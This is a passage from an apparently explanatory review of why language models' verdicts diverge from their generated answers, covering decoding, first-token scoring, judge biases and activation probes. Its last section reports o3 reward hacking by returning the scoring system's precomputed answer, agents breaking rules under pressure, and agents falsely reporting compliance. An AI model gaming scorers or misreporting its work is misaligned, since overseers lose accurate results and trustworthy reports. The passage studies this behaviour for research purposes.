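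The experiments also did not test the answers the model generates freely. GPT-4o mini and other models wrote the responses for the instruction and programming tasks, and the tested model would hardly ever produce many of them. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show any effect on the answer produced by greedy decoding. Better agreement about unlikely strings does not necessarily stop a model from generating answers it judges wrong.

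Correcting for length and word frequency is similarly limited when probability is used to judge grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* pooled thousands of sentences and measured how often a random grammatical one scored above a random ungrammatical one. Even with such corrections, no score did this more than 75% of the time, whereas the models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs.

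### When the first token is not the answer

Many studies score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. This avoids splitting an answer's probability among different wordings, but tuned models often begin with something else, such as "Sure".

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer that each of six tuned models wrote. The models answered questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and were instructed to give only a single letter. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions. The figure was 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version and about 9–15% for three models from the company Mistral. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0% on its written answers but 34.9% by first-token probability.

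All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the mismatch. If a reply begins with an answer letter, that letter was the most probable first token, so the two methods should agree unless the model then changes its answer. Most mismatches must therefore come from replies that begin with a token other than an answer letter.

Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "C" with 0.06 and "A" with 0.03, and that after "Sure" the model chooses A in 80% of cases. The letter score is higher for C, but the model answers A about 75% of the time. These results are consistent because the letter score describes only the 9% of replies that start with "A" or "C".

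Refusals caused many of the mismatches on opinion questions, where the smallest Llama model's mismatch rate reached 66.2%. A model that refuses to answer still has a most probable letter, but reporting that letter as its opinion would be misleading. Including a sample reply in the prompt also distorted the letter scores. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction without an example. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

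*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the stability of models' written answers and first-token choices. Shuffling the options changed the written answers of Llama 2 and Gemma 7B less than their first-token choices. Gemma's two measures disagreed 56.8% of the time, and it scored 50.8% on its written answers but 30.2% by first token. Mistral 7B usually began its answers with a letter, and its two measures were about equally stable. Reading the letter probabilities at the second or third token, where Llama or Gemma tended to put the letter, reduced the difference between the measures only slightly.

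These are old, fairly small models, and the mismatch fell as the Llama models grew. The problem still matters wherever researchers use letter probabilities to find the answer a model endorses, because they may record a judgment–generation gap even when the model's written verdict would have agreed with its free answer. As a simple precaution, researchers can add up the probabilities of the allowed replies. In the experiments of Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, "yes" and "no" held most of the probability, so this objection applies less to their validator scores.

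### Scores and judges on code

Researchers can test whether a program is correct by running it, without relying on a model's judgment or its probabilities. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of rating programs without running them. One asks a model to judge how good a solution is, and the other measures the probability the model assigns to the code given the task.

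The judges, especially the larger models, did well on programs written by language models, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with one very small change that made them wrong. Log-probability did worse on the model-written programs, but it was consistently higher for the original solution than for the altered copy.

An original program and its altered copy are like a minimal pair of sentences, so the difference in their log-probabilities depends mostly on the changed token. For example, if a loop should stop before the end of a list, the model may give a wrong comparison sign a low probability even though a judge reading the whole program overlooks the error.

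The opposite strengths of the two methods give some support to the idea that judging and generating draw on different knowledge, but as with the grammar results, a single body of knowledge could also produce this pattern. The verdicts are also not reliable enough to correct the probabilities. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging code remained biased even when they wrote test cases before scoring it.

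Memorisation could explain part of log-probability's advantage on altered programs. The solutions come from HumanEval-X, a public benchmark, and a model trained on them would give the original text a high probability whether or not it could detect that the altered version fails. Repeating the comparison on programs written after the model's training would separate memorisation from the ability to detect failing programs.

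## Whether the judgment is itself an artifact of decoding

A model's verdict is also generated text, so decoding can distort it as well as the answer. A model that answers every question correctly but is so biased towards "No" that it rejects every answer it judges would show a judgment–generation gap on every question. A bias towards "Yes" can hide a real gap, which is why Li and colleagues randomised which reply counts as consistent.

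### A model that replied YES 1,200 times

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied an extreme case, the very small open model Qwen3-0.6B. Each prompt listed premises and a conclusion, and asked the model whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added negation.

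The model replied YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Its logits contained much more information than its replies. The logit margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and greedy decoding outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, but they tended to be higher for valid conclusions.

The usual measure of such a tendency is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose six conclusions have these margins:

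| Conclusions | Margins |
|---|---|
| Valid | 5.0, 4.2, 3.1 |
| Invalid | 3.6, 2.5, 1.9 |

The three valid and three invalid conclusions make nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion. The valid one has the higher margin in eight of these pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Greedy decoding replies YES to all six conclusions and gets three right. If the model replied YES only when the margin was above 3.0, it would get five right.

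The margins in the experiment had an AUC of 0.887 and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of their 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin did equally well, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

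Decoding loses the verdict here, but not in the way the decoding view describes, because neither a better search nor a different temperature would recover it. The reply is a single token, and YES is more probable than NO at any temperature. At temperature 1, ignoring tokens other than YES and NO, a conclusion with a margin of 3 gets YES about 95% of the time, and one with a margin of 1.9 gets it 87% of the time. Many samples would therefore reveal the ranking, but a majority vote would still accept both conclusions.

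Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about 82%. Villuri and colleagues found that the examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but largely preserved the order of the margins. The examples therefore seem to have corrected the model's bias toward one answer more than they improved its logic. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90%, which is higher than a new threshold could achieve, so reasoning probably does more than correct the bias.

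The lean also depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, reply words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, no matter how well the margins ranked the conclusions.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

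Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on the small model's activations. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures absent from its training data. They use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three reasons why a model's replies might be no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could improve the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
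| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only access to the activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

The small model was mostly miscalibrated. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, which suggests that the margin also did not capture a little of the model's verdict. In the largest Qwen3 model tested, the difference was only 0.008.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
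|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model wrote worse replies than the 4-billion one for a different reason. In 113 of the 1,200 cases, its reply contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as errors. A study that counted such replies as errors when a model judged its own answers would find a gap between answers and judgments where the model had only ignored the format.

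One failure fits none of the three diagnoses. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin AUC fell to 0.03. It ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so changing the threshold could not fix the error. The model had apparently matched the letters to the wrong verdicts.

In the logic task, a false conclusion can sound implausible by itself. Villuri and colleagues measured this effect by showing the model only the conclusion, and a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. The full AUC therefore overstates how well the model checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the valid one, the probe's AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

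A second task removed this clue. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether a given position is where it ends up. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether the answer was right. On paths of four to six moves, the small model again replied YES every time, but now the margin AUC was only 0.538 and the probe's 0.581. The diagnosis was therefore that the model had no verdict, at least in any form that a linear probe could detect. The method would be useless if it found hidden knowledge everywhere, so this negative result counts in its favor.

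On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead was larger than on the logic task, so the logits don't always contain nearly all the information in the activations. Even in the same model, miscalibration explains most of the failure on the logic task but a smaller part of it on the path task.

### Whether earlier probes detected knowledge

Villuri and colleagues raise a broader objection to claims that models know more than they write. Many earlier studies had models write answers freely and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues did the same with logical conclusions, then tried to predict correctness from ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, predictions from these features had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe.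 The model's wrong answers were often fragments, which a reader could recognize from the text alone.

The labels can mislead too. When a study marks answers right if they contain certain keywords, longer answers tend to be marked right more often, so a probe that detects length will appear to detect knowledge.

How serious this is depends on the data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated methods of detecting false statements. But in *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone reached an AUC of 0.664, and comparing responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.894 to 0.881.

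The objection is much weaker against the recall experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, because they rank answers to a single question, so detecting which questions are easy doesn't help. Nearly all the answers were short names, so there were few fragments to spot. The labels were also better than those from keyword matching. For every kind of question, a human check found that at least 91% of the answers marked as right were right.

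A lean towards "True" can't explain their result either, because adding the same amount to every margin doesn't change how the answers rank. They computed P(True) from just two options, so ranking by P(True) is the same as ranking by the margin between their logits. By Villuri and colleagues' test, the probe's lead over P(True) therefore means that part of the verdict was concealed. Yet Villuri and colleagues found almost no concealment in a model of similar size. The results may differ because a logic prompt contains everything needed for the verdict, while a factual question requires the model to recall something.

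Surface features could still have helped the probe a little, because its correct training answers came from greedy decoding and its wrong ones from sampling at temperature 2, which produces stranger text. But a probe that had learned only to score ordinary-looking text higher would have had trouble choosing between two ordinary names. A baseline that used only the text of each answer would show how much surface features helped.

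Park, Pyun and Jo found a similar large gap in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the first probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the model itself. On science and medical questions, it was at most 0.2 points more accurate.

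Park and colleagues' method, KAPPA, adjusts the model's activations as it runs so that the signal for the option it will choose matches the signal for the right option. They report that this raised accuracy and partly carried over to free-form answers. They conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between what the model encodes and what it predicts.

Some of that misalignment may be a tendency to avoid one option. In the questions about social bias, the right answer is "undetermined" about half of the time. Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe did so in 38–51%. A probe trained on such questions can learn how often "undetermined" is right, whether or not the model's activations indicate that it is right in a particular case. Adding a fitted constant to that option's logit and comparing the results with the probe's would show how much of the improvement requires access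 to the activations.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Qwen3-0.6B is an extreme case, but larger models used as judges also tend to favor one verdict. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

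A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that answers are valid if the judge also accepts most invalid ones. If a judge accepts 96% of valid answers and 75% of invalid ones, and a share g of the answers is valid, its acceptance rate is 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g). An acceptance rate of 90% then means that only about 71% of the answers are valid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but it also accepted the lowest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. A higher threshold for accepting feedback would produce the same trade-off. Majority voting among all 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because the models shared a tendency to accept it.

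Other models lean towards "No". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions follow from statements with words such as "probably" and "might". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where the answer is yes or on questions where it is no, whichever was lower. A model that always gives the same reply scores 0, and a coin flip scores 50%. With reasoning switched off or minimized where possible, only nine models scored above 50%.

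Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 57% of the questions where the answer was yes and 82% of those where it was no. This lean towards "No" came entirely from negated questions, such as whether it is invalid to draw a conclusion. On plain questions, the figures were 89% and 87%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that a "yes" to a negative question can mean either agreement or disagreement, so some of these errors may come from the wording of the questions. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "No" even on plain questions, where it was right on 67% of those with the answer yes and 89% of those with the answer no.

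Even a reply of "yes" can mislead, because it combines a verdict, a particular word and often a position in the list of options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these separately in moral dilemmas given to ten recent models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. This bias came mostly from the word "no" and partly from its position. When letters replaced the words, the model hardly leaned towards either verdict.

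GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. It seemed almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", but strongly favoured the affirmative verdict when letters replaced those words. Asking each question in a positive and a negative form would therefore have revealed the bias in Sonnet but not in Luna. Huang also found that these biases had the most effect on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and little effect where it clearly favoured one side. In a test of the judgment–generation gap, they would mainly distort verdicts between answers that the model rates about equally.

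### Leaning towards a position

A forced choice between two responses avoids "yes" and "no", but the responses have to be presented in some order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small models compared pairs of responses, and swapping the order changed which response they preferred in 32–50% of pairs. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 100 of the pairs in the same order with greedy decoding, and no verdict changed, so repetition alone would not have revealed the effect of order.

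The effect is smaller in stronger models but hasn't disappeared. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with reasoning suppressed and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which was also among the most repeatable judges. The gap can be small even when swapping the order changes many verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o mini's gap was only 4.7 points, but on a harder benchmark swapping the order changed 38% of its verdicts.

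A model also doesn't always favour the same position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, GPT-4o mini favoured the second position in 83% of the cases where order affected its choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model picked the first response most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. Correcting for the bias measured on one task may therefore make judgments on another task worse.

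### What a fair measurement needs

A test of the judgment–generation gap should first remove any general lean towards "yes" or "no". Researchers with access to logits can put the model's freely generated answer and each rival answer into the same judging prompt, one at a time, and compare the margins between the "yes" and "no" logits. Any lean that is equal for all the answers cancels out. If researchers need a yes-or-no verdict, they can fit a threshold for the margin on other questions, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

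Researchers would have to set the threshold separately for each wording. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one wording to another with a similar lean, accuracy was 77–83%, but it fell to 63–75% when the leans differed by two standard deviations. Fitting a threshold to known answers also makes the verdicts as accurate as possible, which is not quite the same as finding out what the model endorses. Using the median margin as the threshold avoids this problem, provided half the answers are right.

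A forced-choice test should present the options in both orders. If swapping them changes the verdict, the judge picks the free answer in one order and its rival in the other, so a test that uses a single random order will count half of these cases as gaps. Norman and colleagues found that swapping changed 17% of verdicts for the median judge on their harder benchmark. Order alone would therefore create an apparent gap of 8.5%. It is safer to count an answer as endorsed only if it wins in both orders, and to report the remaining cases separately.

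Researchers should also repeat each judgment, either sampling at temperature 1 or rewording the prompt, because greedy decoding will usually reproduce the same reply. The repeats show how large a gap between answers and judgments noise could produce. Suppose random errors flip 5% of verdicts on pairs of answers. Two repeats would then disagree 9.5% of the time, and a single verdict would contradict the answer the model had originally generated on 5% of questions, even if the model had no real gap. Only a gap larger than 5% would need another explanation.

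When logits are unavailable, a model can state its verdict in its own words and another model can classify it. Huang found that 97.5% of such replies gave a clear verdict, and that classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of them. The verdicts also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, typically at 0.87.

Some of the earlier results already meet part of this standard. Song and colleagues averaged their forced-choice scores over both orders, so a constant lean towards one position can't explain why verdicts and string probabilities disagreed. The grammar verdicts that Dentella and colleagues collected from GPT-3 are more doubtful, because a badly placed threshold could have produced their strong lean towards "yes". The models' logit margins might still have separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In that case, the apparent difference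 between judging and generating would come largely from how the models' scores were converted into answers.

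## Whether sampling explains actions a model judges wrong

A language model can edit files, run tests or send messages when software carries out the model's commands. It may then take an action that it judges wrong when asked about it. This is a judgment–generation gap with an action in place of the free answer. Random sampling can explain such an action if the model rarely takes it, but not if the model usually does, because then its most likely behaviour contradicts its judgment.

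*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap by having a model judge a scenario as an observer, then placing it in the same scenario as the agent and recording which option it takes. The standard is the model's own judgment, so a gap means that the model contradicted itself.

### How often models act against their verdicts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program, but it found the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned that instead.

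The rate depended heavily on the task. o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times.

On the task where every run contained a hack, hacking was o3's normal behaviour, not the result of an unlucky sample. The other rates are harder to interpret because they are averages across tasks. A rate of 0.7% could mean that o3 occasionally hacks on any task, or that it nearly always hacks on a few tasks and never on the rest.

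*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which adapted one of its tests from RE-Bench, also found that o3 reward hacked the most of the five models it tested. o3 often did so even when the prompt told it not to, so failure to recall the rule is unlikely to explain those cases.

Some later studies found much lower rates. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to following the rules, then put them under pressure to break them. A judge scored the stated commitment from 1 to 5, and every run got at least 4. The agents still broke the rules in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM. These violations could be low-probability samples, though again the averages don't show whether they were concentrated in a few scenarios. A general promise to comply is also weaker evidence that a model judges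 a particular act wrong than a verdict on that act would be.

Models sometimes object and act at the same time. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, meaning that it did something beyond writing text. A judge found that the model combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection in 8.57% of them. The share was about 1% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for Llama 4 Scout (137 of 272 cases). These percentages cover only cases in which the model acted, so they don't measure how likely it was to act.

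An agent's report on its own work doesn't reliably show whether it judges its actions wrong. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. In 20 such runs, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance 12 times, described the action without calling it a violation 7 times, and disclosed the violation once, with a justification. A false report doesn't show whether the model thought the action was acceptable, failed to notice the violation or misreported it. Researchers therefore have to ask the model separately whether the action was wrong, with the precautions that any yes-or-no judgment needs.

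### The temperature test for a single decision

When a model decides between two options in a single step, lowering the temperature shows whether an act is a rare draw or the model's most likely choice, because it makes a rare act rarer and the most likely one more common. As in the example about the third president, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. An act with a probability of 3% falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.9409), or about 0.1%. An act with a probability of 80% rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

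With more than two options, the effect of temperature again depends on an act's margin over the most likely alternative, so lowering the temperature can make even an act with a 30% probability more common if every alternative is less likely.

### Gaps that remain at low temperature

If sampling were the main cause, the gap should mostly disappear at low temperatures. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models at a temperature of 0.2. At that setting, an option with a 30% probability against a single alternative at temperature 1 would fall to about 1.4%. They asked whether each model agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 scenarios that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. Separately, they had the model choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. They averaged the replies over eight wordings of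 each task.

Stated values and chosen actions disagreed in 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5) of the 7,392 combinations. When Shen and colleagues repeated some of the prompts ten times, the responses varied by less than 5%, so random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement.

The direction of the mismatches also suggests a systematic cause. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected the value but chose the action that expressed it. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the value but chose the action that did not express it. Random errors could also fall mostly in one direction, because the models agreed with most values, but they would be unlikely to fall in opposite directions in different models.

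It is less clear whether these mismatches are contradictions. In one example, a model agrees with loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, but chooses to publicly criticise members of its religious group instead of giving them unwavering support. Someone can value loyalty and still make that choice. Choosing a described action is also closer to answering a questionnaire than to acting.

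In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which the agent has 50 button presses to collect as much reward as possible. There are several buttons, and each gives a random reward around a fixed average. A standard strategy, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent presses it. The agent then presses the button with the highest score, so it tries every button at least once.

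In 64 copies of the game, Gemma 2 27B had to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time. These two buttons can differ only if the right one is still untried, so the model was avoiding untried buttons. The word "greedy" in the paper's title refers to this habit, not to greedy decoding.

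The default temperature in these evaluations was 0, which means greedy decoding. If that default applied to this experiment, the model's choices were the most probable ones after its own correct calculation, and a lower temperature could not have changed them. Requiring the model to try every button first nearly closed its performance gap with UCB.

This is strong evidence that a model can calculate correctly and then not act on the result. It is weaker evidence of a gap between judgment and generation, because Schmied and colleagues did not ask the model in a separate prompt which button was best. Gemma 2 is also an old and fairly small model.

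### Why long tasks can behave differently

In a long task, an act usually depends on many choices, so lowering the temperature can make the act more common overall even if it would make it rarer in a single decision, or the reverse. Similarly, lowering the temperature made "Los Angeles" rarer even though it was the most probable answer.

Suppose an agent cheats only after making seven particular choices in a row, such as opening the scoring script and reading how it measures speed. If each choice has a probability of 60% at temperature 1, the agent cheats in 0.6⁷, or 2.8%, of runs. At temperature 0.5, each choice has a probability of 69%, and the agent cheats in 7.6% of runs. Under greedy decoding, it always cheats.

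An agent can also seem to cheat habitually even though cheating is an unlikely choice at every point. If it has 50 separate chances to cheat and takes each with a probability of 3%, it cheats at least once in 78% of runs. Halving the temperature cuts that share to about 5%.

| How the act comes about | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
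| One decision, 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Seven choices in a row, 60% each | 2.8% | 7.6% | 100% |
| Fifty separate chances, 3% each | 78% | 4.7% | 0% |

Unlike in these examples, an early choice in a real run changes the text, files and error messages that the model receives later. The rate of an act over whole runs, low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether the act goes against the model's most likely behaviour.

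A more informative test is to save a run just before the act and draw many continuations from that point. This measures how likely the act is once the opportunity has arisen, and it works for models that can only be run at the default temperature. Researchers could also ask the model to judge the act from the same saved point, so that it has the same information as when it acted.

### Errors that vary between runs

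Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into a part that is consistent between runs and a part that varies. They call the consistent part bias, meaning that the model tends towards a particular wrong result, and the varying part variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent part. They computed the split between consistent and inconsistent error in several ways and got similar results.

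Suppose a model takes a wrong action with probability p in a single decision. In the version of the measure based on squared differences, the average error is 2p, the squared bias is 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p, the probability that the model does not take the wrong action. It is 97% for an action taken in 3% of runs and 20% for one taken in 80%.

The split also distinguishes between models with the same average error rate. If a model reward hacks in 30% of runs on every task, its error-incoherence is 70%. If it always hacks on three tasks out of ten and never on the others, its overall rate is still 30%, but its error-incoherence is 0%.

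Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software issues from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For the software issues, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

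Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though both groups had similar accuracy. Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

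Averaging answers should reduce errors that vary between runs. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change.

These results suggest that many failures on long tasks are not the model's most likely behaviour, but they don't show that random sampling caused them. The 30 samples for the multiple-choice questions came from prompts with ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples per set, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt and would remain under greedy decoding. The researchers also measured errors against the right answer rather than the answer the model endorsed.

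*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison of attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

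RobertM, in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure is only a share of the error, so a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments on model size, coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the link with size is complex but the link with length is robust, and that a model whose errors mostly vary is less worrying because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between runs. The authors later edited their blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the makeup of the errors.

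*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a further objection, that incoherence combines failures with different causes and different fixes.

The findings also don't carry over easily to reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers intended. They expect such a mismatch to produce consistent errors, which could come to dominate as models improve. o3 hacked one task in every run, which fits that pattern.

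### Rare acts and remedies

An act can matter even if it is rarely sampled. If it appears in 3% of runs, about 30 of 1,000 runs will contain it, yet a test of 20 runs has a 54% chance of missing it. Selecting runs by score can also make the act much more common in the final output. If software samples sixteen solutions and keeps the highest-scoring one, and a hack that appears in 3% of solutions always scores highest, the software will keep a hack 39% of the time.

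If the acts are rare draws, a change in decoding should help. Lowering the temperature is enough for a single decision. In a longer task, the software could sample several proposals for the next action and carry out the most common one. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging over whole runs is usually impractical for agents because the software can't undo their actions, so it has to choose among the proposals before each action.

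If the act is the model's most likely choice, both measures would make it more frequent. Developers would then have to close the loophole or train the model to behave differently. Schmied and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning. This increased the share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tried by 12 percentage points, but it still explored too little.

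The other explanations call for different remedies. If the model fails to recall a rule it knows, a reminder just before the decision should be enough, but o3's hacking after explicit instructions suggests this often fails. If judging and acting draw on different knowledge, training has to connect them, for example by rewarding actions that match the model's own verdict. Having the model write its verdict first may not work, since the models in *Lumen-bench* sometimes objected and acted in the same response.

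If the model has no stable preference and the two prompts bring out different characters, developers would need to train one character that behaves the same way as observer and as agent. *Principled Under Pressure* concludes that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, determines whether a model acts on its own moral judgment. That conclusion is compatible with the last two explanations, but it gives little reason to expect a different temperature to fix the problem.
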